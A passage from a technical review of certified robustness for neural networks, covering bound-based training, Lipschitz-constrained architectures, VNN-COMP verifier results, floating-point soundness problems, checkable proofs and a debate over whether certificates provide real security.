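| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.2% | 90.0% | 87.0% | 91.5% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.2% | 66.7% | 74.0% | 74.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.7% | 36.7% | 34.1% | 39.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.7% | 23.0% | 21.8% | 22.2% |

With PGPE, CROWN beat IBP in all four settings, which supports the view that optimisation causes much of the paradox. But IBP with ordinary gradients still did best at the two larger radii.

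Randomized gradient smoothing (RGS) averages the ordinary gradients at two randomly altered copies of the weights, and runs up to 40 times faster than PGPE. But gradients on either side of a jump don't reflect the jump itself. In the one-neuron example, these gradients are all 0 or 1, so their average still points the wrong way. Balauca and colleagues acknowledge that RGS may not recover the smoothed loss's gradient when the original loss has jumps, which makes the method's success harder to explain.

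RGS did work on larger networks, as these results for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 show:

| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 layers, 281,000 weights | IBP | 54.9% | 45.4% |
| | MTL-IBP | 67.0% | 53.8% |
| | CROWN | 65.4% | 53.2% |
| | CROWN with RGS | 67.9% | 54.9% |
| 5 layers, 1.25 million weights | MTL-IBP | 70.6% | 56.4% |
| | CROWN with RGS | 72.6% | 59.3% |
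| 7 layers, 17.2 million weights | IBP | 67.5% | 56.0% |
| | MTL-IBP | 78.8% | 63.2% |

Among networks of equal size, CROWN with RGS had the highest clean and certified accuracy. But on the smallest network, CROWN beat IBP by almost eight points without smoothing, and RGS added less than two. Tighter bounds therefore do not always train worse networks. Jovanović's team used larger radii and certified each network with the relaxation used to train it, while Balauca's team used a branch-and-bound verifier for every network.

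RGS only doubles the computation needed for CROWN training, but CROWN alone already takes too much to train the seven-layer network. MTL-IBP can train that network, and reaches a certified accuracy about four points higher than the best network trained with loss smoothing. In 2026, De Palma still described IBP as the method of choice for computing training bounds.

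## Can a network be built so that one forward pass gives the certificate?

A Lipschitz constant limits how fast a function can change. If we know a network's constant, the scores from one ordinary prediction are enough for a certificate, and the verifier needs no intervals or case splits. The hard part is building a network that has a small known constant and still produces large margins.

### From a margin to a radius

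A function f has Lipschitz constant L if, for all inputs x and x′,

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

Suppose f is the correct class's score minus a rival's, and f equals m at the input x. Reducing f to zero means changing it by m, which requires moving the input by at least m/L. The prediction therefore holds at any smaller distance.

With several classes, designers usually bound the whole list of scores instead of each lead. The lead falls fastest when the correct score drops by some amount t and the rival's rises by t. The list of scores has then moved a Euclidean distance of √2·t, while the lead has fallen by 2t, or √2 times as much. If the list has constant L in the ℓ2 norm, this gives

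certified ℓ2 radius = margin / (√2 · L)

In the ℓ∞ norm, a perturbation of size ε can lower the top score and raise the runner-up's score by up to Lε each, where L is the network's Lipschitz constant. The certified radius is therefore the margin between the two scores divided by 2L. Brau and colleagues show that randomized smoothing's radius also follows from a Lipschitz bound, because Φ⁻¹ of the vote share has a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise.

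### Why ordinary networks get tiny radii

Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, but multiplying the constants of its layers gives an upper bound that is easy to compute. If one layer magnifies a change by at most a and the next by at most b, together they magnify it by at most ab. In the ℓ2 norm, the constant of a linear layer is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which its matrix can stretch a vector. ReLU has constant 1.

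This product bound is loose because successive layers rarely stretch the same direction. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next does the reverse. Together they leave the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the product bound is 4. For ten such pairs in a row, the bound is over a million, while the true constant is still 1.

Ordinary training doesn't keep the true Lipschitz constant small either. Brau and colleagues plot the margin of a ResNet-56, a standard image classifier, around one CIFAR-10 image. The margin is 10.2 at the image but falls to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. For the same image, a classifier with constant 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24.

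### A case where the product bound is exact

The margin of the two-input example network is 2.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The first layer's weight matrix has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). It is √2 times an orthogonal matrix, which preserves the length of vectors, so the layer stretches every change by exactly √2. The last layer's weights, (−1, −1), also have length √2. With a factor of 1 for the ReLU, the product bound is √2 × 1 × √2 = 2. This bound applies to the margin itself, so the certificate needs no further factor of √2. At the origin the margin is 2.5, so the certified radius is 2.5/2 = 1.25.

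The margin reaches zero at (1.25, 0), so no larger radius is possible. CROWN certifies an ℓ2 radius of only about 1.04.

The bound is exact because the first layer stretches all directions equally. The last layer responds most to equal changes in both hidden neurons, and a move along x₁ produces that change with the first layer's maximum stretch. If a matrix stretches some directions more than others, the product bound can be loose, because it uses the largest stretch even when the next layer barely responds to that direction. Stacked orthogonal matrices avoid this looseness because each one preserves length in every direction.

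The ReLUs still make the certificate loose at other points. At (−1, 0) both are off, and the margin and certified radius are again 2.5 and 1.25, but the true distance to the decision boundary is 2.25. The certified radius is too small because it allows for the margin falling at the full rate of 2 from the start, when the margin actually stays constant as x₁ rises from −1 to 0.

### Layers with a constant of 1

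Most designs give every layer a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. An early approach added a penalty to the loss that pushes each weight matrix towards an orthogonal one, but this makes the matrices only approximately orthogonal. Most later methods train an unconstrained matrix θ and compute from it a layer that always satisfies the constraint. Brau and colleagues list the formulas, in which A = θ − θᵀ and D is a diagonal matrix whose i-th diagonal entry is the sum of the absolute values in row i of θᵀθ.

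| Construction | Weight matrix or layer | Effect on the length of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Cayley | (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ | Preserves it |
| Skew-orthogonal convolution (SOC) | I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + … | Preserves it, apart from the error of cutting off the series |
| Almost-orthogonal layer (AOL) | θD^(−1/2) | Never increases it |
| SDP-based Lipschitz layer (SLL) | x − 2θD⁻¹ReLU(θᵀx + b) | Never increases it |
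| Block reflector (BRO) | I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ | Preserves it |

For a two-by-two layer, A contains a single free number, *a*. SOC turns A into a rotation by *a* radians and Cayley turns it into a rotation by 2·arctan(*a*), so the layer remains a rotation whatever value *a* takes during training.

AOL takes less computation because it only rescales the columns of θ. It divides the example's first layer by √2, which gives an exactly orthogonal matrix. If a matrix has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), the rescaled matrix preserves the length of vectors in one direction but shrinks those in another to 0.41 of their length. In practice, AOL layers become nearly orthogonal by the end of training.

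BRO reverses every direction spanned by the columns of V and leaves the perpendicular directions unchanged. V can have far fewer columns than rows, which saves time and memory. A single BRO layer can't represent every orthogonal matrix, but *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that deep networks made from BRO layers do at least as well as those made from other orthogonal layers.

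Convolutions are harder to make orthogonal, because making each part of a filter orthogonal is not enough. Cayley and BRO layers use a Fourier transform to turn the convolution into a separate matrix multiplication at each frequency, then make each of those matrices orthogonal. SOC applies its series to every input as a chain of convolutions, which slows down prediction.

Lai and colleagues tested seven kinds of layer in LiResNet, a residual network from 2023 that normally estimates each block's Lipschitz constant and penalises large ones. On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, certified accuracy ranged only from 76.4% to 78.3%, with BRO highest. The layers differed more in memory use, with twelve BRO layers fitting on the hardware compared with six Cayley layers.

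The rest of the network must obey the constraint too. Batch normalisation can magnify changes without limit, and an ordinary residual connection, which adds a block's input to its output, can double them. *Orthogonium* (Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues, 2025), a software library, provides replacements such as a weighted average of input and output. Its tests also showed that a published activation function had a constant of √2 instead of 1, so ten layers of it could raise the network's constant to 32.

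### Replacing ReLU

ReLU never magnifies a change, but it erases any change to a neuron that is off. After many layers, little of the original signal may remain, so the scores respond weakly to the input and the margins stay small. Constrained networks of ordinary ReLU layers cannot represent |x| exactly, because that function has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at 0, and ReLU must reduce the slope somewhere.

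MinMax activations solve this by sorting neurons in pairs, so (a, b) becomes (max(a, b), min(a, b)). Sorting only reorders the two values, so it preserves the length of small changes. The absolute value also preserves it, because it changes only signs. Since max(a, b) = (a + b + |a − b|)/2, a network can compute MinMax by rotating each pair by 45 degrees, taking the absolute value of one coordinate and rotating back.

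SLL keeps ReLU, but its residual connection avoids the problem. For a scalar input with θ = 1 and b = 0, the layer computes x − 2ReLU(x), which is −|x|.

### Training for large margins

The constraint alone does not reduce clean accuracy, because dividing any network's scores by its Lipschitz constant gives a network with constant 1 and the same predictions. The resulting margins may be tiny, though, and accuracy falls because training also has to enlarge them. With L = 1, a certificate at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 requires a margin of 0.20, and one at radius 1 requires 1.41. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) reports a single architecture that reached either 93.2% accuracy or 61.7% certified accuracy, depending on the loss function.

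A common loss subtracts a fixed amount from the correct class's score, so the loss stays high until that class's margin over the others exceeds that amount. Lai and colleagues argue that a constrained network can't give every example a large margin. Their logit annealing loss therefore gives less weight to examples whose margin is already large. On ImageNet at 36/255, it raised LiResNet's certified accuracy from 35.3% to 36.6%. Changing the pooling layer and switching to BRO layers produced BRONet, which reached 37.6%.

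### Why standard attention has no global constant

Most large models today are transformers, whose attention layers take weighted averages of tokens, the pieces of text or image the model processes. The weights depend on products of the tokens, so a small change in one token can have an arbitrarily large effect when other tokens are large.

Take three tokens that are single numbers, q, t and −t, and give token j a weight proportional to e^(q·xⱼ), where xⱼ is its value. The output for the first token is then

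(q·e^(q²) + t·e^(qt) − t·e^(−qt)) / (e^(q²) + e^(qt) + e^(−qt))

At q = 0, the output is 0 and its slope with respect to q is (1 + 2t²)/3. This slope is 67 for t = 10 and 6,667 for t = 100. It grows without limit as t increases, so no Lipschitz constant holds for all inputs.

Attention has a Lipschitz constant if the tokens are bounded, but the constant can be very large. Researchers have also changed the attention formula, for instance by replacing the dot products with negative squared distances, but the constant then grows with sequence length. According to Brau and colleagues, nobody has certified a transformer at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

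### Scaling to two billion parameters

*LipNeXt* describes a network that borrows the simple, repeated blocks of modern transformers but uses neither attention nor convolutions. Instead of computing orthogonal matrices from free ones, the training program updates them directly. An ordinary gradient step would make a matrix X slightly non-orthogonal, so the program converts the gradient into a small matrix Δ with Δᵀ = −Δ and sets

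X ← X · exp(Δ)

Since exp(Δ) is orthogonal, X stays orthogonal. SOC uses the same exponential, but this method applies it only to a small update, so a few terms of the series are usually enough. Once per pass through the data, the program replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one to remove accumulated errors.

To combine information from neighbouring pixels, LipNeXt shifts some channels of the image by one pixel. The paper justifies this choice with a theorem that a convolution on a single channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves all lengths only if its filter has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the image and perhaps flips its sign. LipNeXt shifts a sixteenth of the channels in each of four directions, and orthogonal matrices mix the channels before and after. On CIFAR-10 this gave 85.0% clean accuracy, compared with 62.2% without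 shifts and 79.0% when every channel was shifted.

The table shows results on ImageNet. The two radii use separately trained networks.

| Network | Parameters | Clean / certified, ℓ2 radius 36/255 | Clean / certified, ℓ2 radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6% / 35.0% | 18.8% / 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3% / 37.6% | – |
| BRONet with generated training images | 86 million | 52.3% / 40.7% | – |
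| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9% / 40.3% | 40.2% / 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% / 41.2% | 41.0% / 22.4% |

At the smaller radius, the largest LipNeXt certifies only half a point more than the best BRONet, which has less than a twentieth of its parameters but was trained with extra images. The gain at radius 1 is much larger, but the only comparison at that radius is with a 51-million-parameter LiResNet, so the gain could come from the design, the size, or both. On CIFAR-10, where the networks are about equally large, LipNeXt leads BRONet by 0.6 points at 36/255 and by 3.4 points at 108/255, so the design does help, mostly at larger radii.

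Both radii are small. Spread evenly over an ImageNet photograph, even the larger one changes each number by less than one grey level.

LipNeXt's matrix multiplications also run well at low numerical precision. The billion-parameter network took 8.9 minutes for one pass through ImageNet on eight H100 GPUs. The much smaller BRONet took 10.5 minutes, because its Fourier transforms need complex numbers at higher precision.

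The LipNeXt team measured the effect of size on 400 of the ImageNet classes at radius 1:

| Width, with 32 layers | Clean / certified | Layers, with width 2,048 | Clean / certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 40.5% / 22.9% | 8 | 30.7% / 22.4% |
| 1,456 | 43.5% / 24.5% | 16 | 43.5% / 24.7% |
| 2,048 | 45.8% / 26.2% | 32 | 45.8% / 26.2% |
| 2,896 | 48.5% / 28.2% | 64 | 47.0% / 26.9% |
| 4,096 | 51.7% / 30.0% | 128 | 47.5% / 26.8% |

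Certified accuracy kept rising with width but levelled off with depth after 64 layers. With a fixed total of a billion parameters, 32 layers did best, at 30.0%, while the other depths, from 8 to 128 layers, gave between 28.6% and 29.6%. These differences may not mean much, because the paper gives two results for a network with 128 layers and width 2,048, 26.8% in one comparison and 28.9% in the other, without explaining the gap.

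Larger networks also need more data. On CIFAR-10, going from 64 million to 256 million parameters raised clean accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered certified accuracy at a perturbation radius of 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. With images from a generative model added to the training set, a 512-million-parameter network reached 92.7% clean accuracy and 55.8% certified accuracy.

### Networks for the ℓ∞ norm

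These ℓ2 radii give little protection against ℓ∞ attacks, because changing every number in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves the input an ℓ2 distance of 1.74. A network can be built to have Lipschitz constant 1 in the ℓ∞ norm, but ordinary layers perform poorly under this constraint. The ℓ∞ constant of a linear layer is the largest sum of absolute weights feeding any one neuron, so the absolute weights on all of a neuron's inputs can sum to at most 1.

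Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, proved that this makes even logical OR hard. Suppose a network must put the all-zero input in one class, and every input with a single 1 among d positions in the other. These points are a distance of 1 apart, so a radius of ½ is possible in principle. A short argument shows why ordinary layers fall so far short:

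1. Switching on input i alone changes a first-layer neuron by at most the size of its weight on i. Added up over all d inputs, these changes total at most 1.
2. Each later neuron also has a total weight of at most 1, so the same limit holds for every neuron and every score.
3. The lead is a difference of two scores, so its changes total at most 2, and at least one input changes it by no more than 2/d.
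4. If every point has a margin of at least m, that input must swing the lead by at least 2m. So m is at most 1/d, and the certified radius, m/2, is at most 1/(2d).

The limit is 1/6,144 for an input the size of a CIFAR-10 image. It holds for any number of layers and any activation with Lipschitz constant 1 that acts on each neuron separately.

MinMax avoids this limit only in deep networks, because it compares two values at a time and needs about log₂ d layers to find the largest of d inputs. A shallow MinMax network certified 2% of MNIST test images at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3.

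*Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons* (2021) replaced the weighted sum altogether. Each neuron in an ℓ∞-distance net computes

y = max over i of |xᵢ − wᵢ|, plus b

If no input changes by more than ε, neither does y, whatever the weights are. With every wᵢ equal to −c and b = −c, for a large enough c, the neuron outputs the largest input, so it can compute OR. But only the input that differs most from its weight affects the output, so each training example gives a neuron very little gradient to learn from. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) identifies this lack of smoothness as a major challenge and improves the results with a better training procedure.

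SortNet, by Zhang and colleagues, uses all the inputs to each neuron. The neuron shifts its inputs, takes absolute values, sorts them from largest to smallest and adds them up with weights (1 − ρ), (1 − ρ)ρ, (1 − ρ)ρ² and so on. These weights sum to at most 1, which keeps the Lipschitz constant at 1. Setting ρ = 0 gives the ℓ∞-distance net. Training avoids sorting by dropping each value with probability ρ and taking the largest one left, which on average equals the weighted sum.

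The next table compares these networks on CIFAR-10 with the IBP-based results that Mao and colleagues obtained in CTBench.

| Method | Clean / certified, 2/255 | Clean / certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞-distance net, improved training | 60.6% / 54.1% | 54.3% / 40.1% |
| SortNet | 66.0% / 56.7% | 54.8% / 40.4% |
| IBP | 67.5% / 56.0% | 48.5% / 35.3% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8% / 64.4% | 54.3% / 35.4% |

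SortNet's five-point lead at 8/255 means that the stall Kaulen and colleagues found at large radii applies to IBP-based training, not to deterministic certification as a whole. PGD attacks against SortNet failed on 41.5% of images, so a perfect verifier could raise its certified accuracy by at most 1.1 points.

SortNet does not have this advantage in other settings. At 2/255 it trails MTL-IBP by almost eight points, and on TinyImageNet at 1/255 its best version certifies 18.2% of images, compared with 27.7% for MTL-IBP. Its layers are fully connected, so their structure does not encode which pixels are neighbours, and Zhang and colleagues suggest trying convolutional versions next.

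## How large a network can be verified, and can the verdict be trusted?

The best evidence on how large a network can be verified comes from VNN-COMP, an annual competition that runs verifiers on a shared set of problems. Verifiers have proved properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but in 2026 only two of the competing tools could prove anything about one controller with 275 parameters. The competition's results also show how often verifiers give wrong answers and how easily a false proof can go unnoticed.

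### How the competition works

Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The property specifies a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs, so checking the robustness of one image at one radius is a single problem. A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, loses 150 for an incorrect answer, and gets nothing if it stops without an answer or runs out of time. The organisers group the problems into benchmarks and scale the scores so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100. A benchmark with 12 problems therefore counts as much as one with 1,080. Teams choose their own settings and one of three equally priced cloud machines.

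Seven tools competed in 2025, and α,β-CROWN finished ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT, as Kaulen and colleagues describe. Thirteen tools took part in 2026. The table gives results that Ladner and colleagues report for the main track's 24 benchmarks.

| Place | Tool | Score, out of 2,400 | Problems solved, out of 3,373 | Incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
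| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 0 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 14 |

The leading tools combine fast bounds, computed on a GPU, with branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases. Konstantin Kaulen wrote SuperSimple as a baseline that doesn't split. It runs a PGD attack, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and then stops. It solved 46% of the problems, but mostly by finding counterexamples. It proved 544 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 1,982.

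Vibecheck is a new verifier that Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe of Stony Brook University built in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. They say it combines known techniques (zonotopes, integer programming, slopes optimised as in α-CROWN) with a GPU branch-and-bound solver that they call "maybe new". It scored within 3% of α,β-CROWN, whose developers have been publishing its methods since 2018. An AI coding agent can evidently now reproduce most of what a specialist group has learned about engineering a verifier, at least when the methods are public and the problems are available for testing.

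The scores may overstate both leaders' performance. The α,β-CROWN team proposed at least seven of the 24 benchmarks, and Bak proposed or co-proposed three, so each team knew some of the problems unusually well.

### What makes a network hard to verify

The next table shows how many problems the top three tools solved on six of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Problems | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT |
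|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone stability (LSNC-ReLU) | 275 | 6 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 8 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 186 | 186 | 186 |
| Vision transformers (ViT) | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 111 | 70 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 160 | 158 | 119 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 | 18 | 16 | 15 |

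The number of parameters mainly affects the time and memory needed to compute one bound. The ImageNet classifier VGG-16 has about 103 million of its 138 million parameters in a single affine layer, which linear relaxation handles exactly. Bounds become loose because of unstable neurons, whose number depends on the property being verified. The 18 VGG-16 properties allow changes to anywhere from one input number to all 150,528. The first layer has 3.2 million neurons, but a single input number feeds at most 576 of them, so the others keep fixed values. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties, with an average time limit of 20 minutes. That is an achievement for a network of this size, but proving 18 selected properties doesn't establish a certified accuracy on ImageNet.

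The ReluSplitter benchmark isolates the effect of unstable neurons. Its authors rewrite a network so that it computes the same function with fewer stable neurons. Suppose a neuron's input z always lies between 1 and 3, so that its ReLU simply outputs z. The expression

ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z) + 2

also equals z, but both of its ReLUs are unstable. The benchmark mixes original and rewritten problems. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120, while PyRAT solved 94 and SuperSimple 52.

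A large network can still be practical to verify if it has few inputs, because the verifier can split the input ranges instead of the neurons. Each ACAS Xu network has only five inputs, which describe the positions and movements of two aircraft. When researchers first verified these networks in 2017, some properties took days to check, and other checks never finished. Three tools now solve all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. The lattice networks have two inputs, and five tools solved every problem on them, although the largest network has 67 million parameters.

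The size of the input region also matters. The 275-parameter network comes from a benchmark on the stability of a simulated drone. Its properties cover ring-shaped regions of the drone's possible states rather than a small ball around one example. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved 68 properties and refuted the other 12, but no other tool proved any. MetaRoom, at the opposite extreme, tests whether image classifiers tolerate camera movements of, for example, a hundredth of a millimetre. Eight tools solved at least 90 of its 100 problems, on networks with up to 7.4 million parameters.

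A verifier can also fail because of the type of operations in the network. One benchmark uses traffic-sign classifiers with binary weights and activations that jump between −1 and 1. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 properties, but no tool proved any of the properties.

Transformers are hard to verify because attention multiplies variables together and applies a softmax, and both operations need extra relaxations. The ViT benchmark uses tiny, simplified transformers with two or three layers and three attention heads. Its designers also replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation, which is easier to verify because it uses fixed averages after training. The networks classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. At a radius of 1/255 and with 100 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN proved 61.5% of the properties. The designers had already removed images that a simple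 CROWN-like method could verify and images on which PGD found an adversarial example, so this figure isn't a certified accuracy.

### Timeouts on networks trained for verification

How a network was trained can matter more than any of this. Adversarially trained networks were almost impossible to verify in the CTBench experiments. Networks trained with MTL-IBP are far easier to verify, but verifying them completely is still not easy. When Kaulen tested the six MTL-IBP networks from the 2026 competition, 2,994 of α,β-CROWN's 60,000 runs reached the 1,000-second limit. Those runs alone used about 35 days of computing time.

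| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Timeouts, standard network | Timeouts, wider network |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 6.58% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 1.34% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 2.36% | 4.01% |

For a fixed network, a larger radius makes verification harder. But the networks trained and tested at the larger CIFAR-10 radius timed out least often, probably because training at that radius forces the intervals to be tight. This training also leaves the networks with low accuracy.

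Timeouts also make it hard to compare networks. At 2/255, the wider network's true robust accuracy lies between 60.28%, its certified accuracy, and 74.61%, the figure if every timed-out image is robust. The standard network's lies between 66.04% and 72.62%, so these results don't show which network is more robust.

Kaulen turned these networks into a benchmark of 60 problems, 18 of which had timed out in his own runs. The competition allowed six minutes per problem on average. α,β-CROWN solved 38, Vibecheck 33, NeuralSAT 20 and PyRAT 16. SuperSimple, which uses linear bounds without splitting, found 11 counterexamples but proved none of the properties.

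### How rounding can make a proof false

The soundness arguments behind all these methods assume exact arithmetic. Computers usually work with floating-point numbers, which have limited precision, and round after every operation. A 32-bit floating-point number, for example, can't represent 16,777,217 and rounds it to 16,777,216. Suppose a network computes its margin as

(x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216 − 0.5

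At x = 1 the exact margin is 0.5, so a verifier that uses exact arithmetic can certify the prediction. When the program runs, the first sum rounds back to 16,777,216 and the margin is −0.5. If the program subtracted before adding x, it would get the right answer. The same network can therefore give different predictions on two machines that add numbers in different orders.

The verifier's own calculations round too, so its lower bound can be slightly above the true minimum. Researchers have demonstrated both problems. Some found altered images that fooled a network even though an exact verifier had certified its prediction. Others built networks with very large weights in which rounding hid a backdoor from the verifier. With weights of ordinary size, the rounding errors are tiny, so a certificate with a comfortable margin is unlikely to fail this way by accident. The risk is greater when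 the bound is close to zero, or when the person who supplies the network wants the verifier to fail.

A verifier can keep its bounds valid by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. PyRAT's developers say it is sound under floating-point arithmetic, but since 2026 they have specified that this applies when it runs on a CPU. They entered that year's competition with a GPU machine. The developers of *ny*, an early-stage verifier from alabsystems, say it computes certified bounds on rounding errors for every verdict.

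Careful rounding inside the verifier does not guarantee how the deployed program will behave. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) argue in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that safety-critical systems need a proof about the software itself. General software verification tools can in principle provide one, because they can reason about floating-point arithmetic and other details of the code.

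### How the competition checks answers

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. The organisers do this, but rounding creates borderline cases. Until 2025 they accepted counterexamples that exceeded the stated limits by no more than a small tolerance. If a pixel's value had to be at most 0.6, one tool could submit a counterexample with that pixel just above 0.6, while another correctly proved that no input within the limits changed the prediction. Both answers could then count as correct.

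Since 2026 the input must satisfy the limits exactly, and the organisers run every counterexample in one fixed software environment. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is valid, and any tool that claimed a proof loses 150 points. If the output violates the property only when the organisers allow an error of up to 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets its 10 points, but tools that claimed a proof aren't penalised. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this is a compromise, since the reference software also rounds.

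Proofs get no comparable check. The organisers usually don't know the right answer, so a claimed proof stands unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. SobolBox, for example, samples inputs, searches for the highest and lowest outputs, and reports a proof if none of the outputs it finds breaks the property. Its author calls these results "high-confidence but unsound". SobolBox still received credit for 204 proofs and had only two incorrect answers. On one benchmark of image generators, it received credit for nine proofs, one more than any other tool.

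The ViT benchmark has the same weakness. Its designers removed the images on which they could find adversarial examples, and they warn that it may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT, a tool that finished tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 ViT problems, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. But ACT solved only a quarter of the CIFAR-100 problems and gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks, so its ViT result is doubtful until someone confirms it.

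Two benchmarks test soundness directly. SAT ReLU encodes 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable logical formulas as networks, so the correct answers are known in advance. Four tools got all 100 right. SoundnessBench, from the α,β-CROWN team, contains problems with planted counterexamples that attacks such as PGD have trouble finding. An unsound verifier is likely to wrongly report some of these problems as verified.

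| Tool on SoundnessBench (60 problems) | Proofs | Counterexamples | Incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 |

α,β-CROWN solved six more problems than Vibecheck, but its one incorrect answer cost it first place on its own team's benchmark.

The counts of incorrect answers don't show how many false proofs there were, because they also include missing or invalid counterexamples. Agate, a new tool, had 955 incorrect answers, which its author blames mostly on a last-minute bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, of which 86 were on a benchmark of sentence classifiers. Without penalties, it would have finished third instead of fourth. nnenum, a tool that has competed for years, had 58. Vibecheck, PyRAT and three other tools had none, which is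 encouraging but means only that nobody found an error in their answers on these problems.

A quick way to look for bugs in a verifier is to run the network on sample inputs and check that every neuron's value lies inside the interval the verifier computed for it. A value outside its interval proves that the verifier is unsound. ACT includes this check, and its ten incorrect answers suggest that sampling alone doesn't catch every fault.

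### Proofs that another program can check

A better solution is for the verifier to output a proof that a much simpler program can check. For linear constraints, the proof can be a short list of numbers. In the two-input example from earlier sections, one part of the branch-and-bound search has both hidden neurons switched on, so the margin is 2.5 − z₁ − z₂. A changed prediction would require

z₁ + z₂ ≥ 2.5

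But z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁, and x₁ ≤ 1. Multiplying the second inequality by 2 gives z₁ + z₂ ≤ 2, which contradicts the first inequality. The checker needs only the multipliers 1 and 2 for this part. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution.

The checker multiplies each inequality by its multiplier, adds the results and confirms the contradiction. It can use exact fractions to avoid rounding. It must also confirm that the parts cover every case and that each relaxation used in the proof is valid. It does not rely on the search that found the multipliers, so it can catch a false certificate caused by a bug in the verifier. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues built an independent checker of this kind for proofs from Marabou, a successor to Reluplex. They also see it as a way to use neural network verifiers inside theorem provers, which accept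 only results they can check.

A drawback of checkable proofs is that every part of the search needs its own proof, and hard problems can have millions of parts. VNN-COMP does not yet require such proofs, though Ladner and colleagues describe requiring them as a longer-term goal. Even a checked proof covers only the network as a mathematical function, so rounding in the deployed program needs separate treatment.

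### Does a certificate make a model secure?

Cullen and colleagues argue in their 2025 position paper that a model may still not be secure even if the proof is correct and the program behaves exactly as the mathematics predicts. They object that wrong predictions and already altered inputs can also be certified, and they make several arguments about how people would use certificates in practice.

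Cullen and colleagues suggest that certification today may be closer to "security theater" than to security. They worry most about the word "guarantee", because a company that believes its model is provably robust may drop other defences, although the proof covers only one kind of attack. These certificates offer no protection against backdoors planted during training or against theft of the model. Even for altered inputs, an attacker can choose a change that the certificate doesn't cover. An ℓ∞ certificate at 1/255 does not rule out an attack that changes a single pixel by two grey levels, and rotating or shifting an image slightly can move it far outside any certified ball.

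Certificates might help an attacker. If a system reveals the certified radius for an input, the attacker knows that no adversarial example lies within that radius and can start searching beyond it. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. They also want researchers to report memory and computing needs in a form that practitioners can compare. They praise VNN-COMP as a model for this, but note that it omits randomized smoothing and Lipschitz-bounded networks. On the security of the code itself, they cite differential privacy, a field in which researchers prove limits on how much a data release can reveal about any individual. Those researchers found practical attacks based on rounding only after they began to examine how people would deploy the methods.

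The paper considers two replies. The first is that partial protection is better than none. The paper accepts this but argues that a false sense of security could outweigh the benefit. The second is that certification is still basic research aimed at experts, who understand its limits. The paper responds that even experts need clear statements of scope, and that other people will eventually rely on the results.

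A defender of certification can also argue that certified accuracy already penalises a classifier that always gives the same answer. Revealing a radius may save an attacker some effort, but it does not create adversarial examples inside the ball. Hiding the radius helps little against an attacker who has the network's weights, because that attacker can run the verifier too. A sound certificate also rules out attacks within its stated set that nobody has invented yet. The claim that certificates make users careless needs evidence about users of certified models, but the studies that Cullen and colleagues cite concern privacy guarantees.

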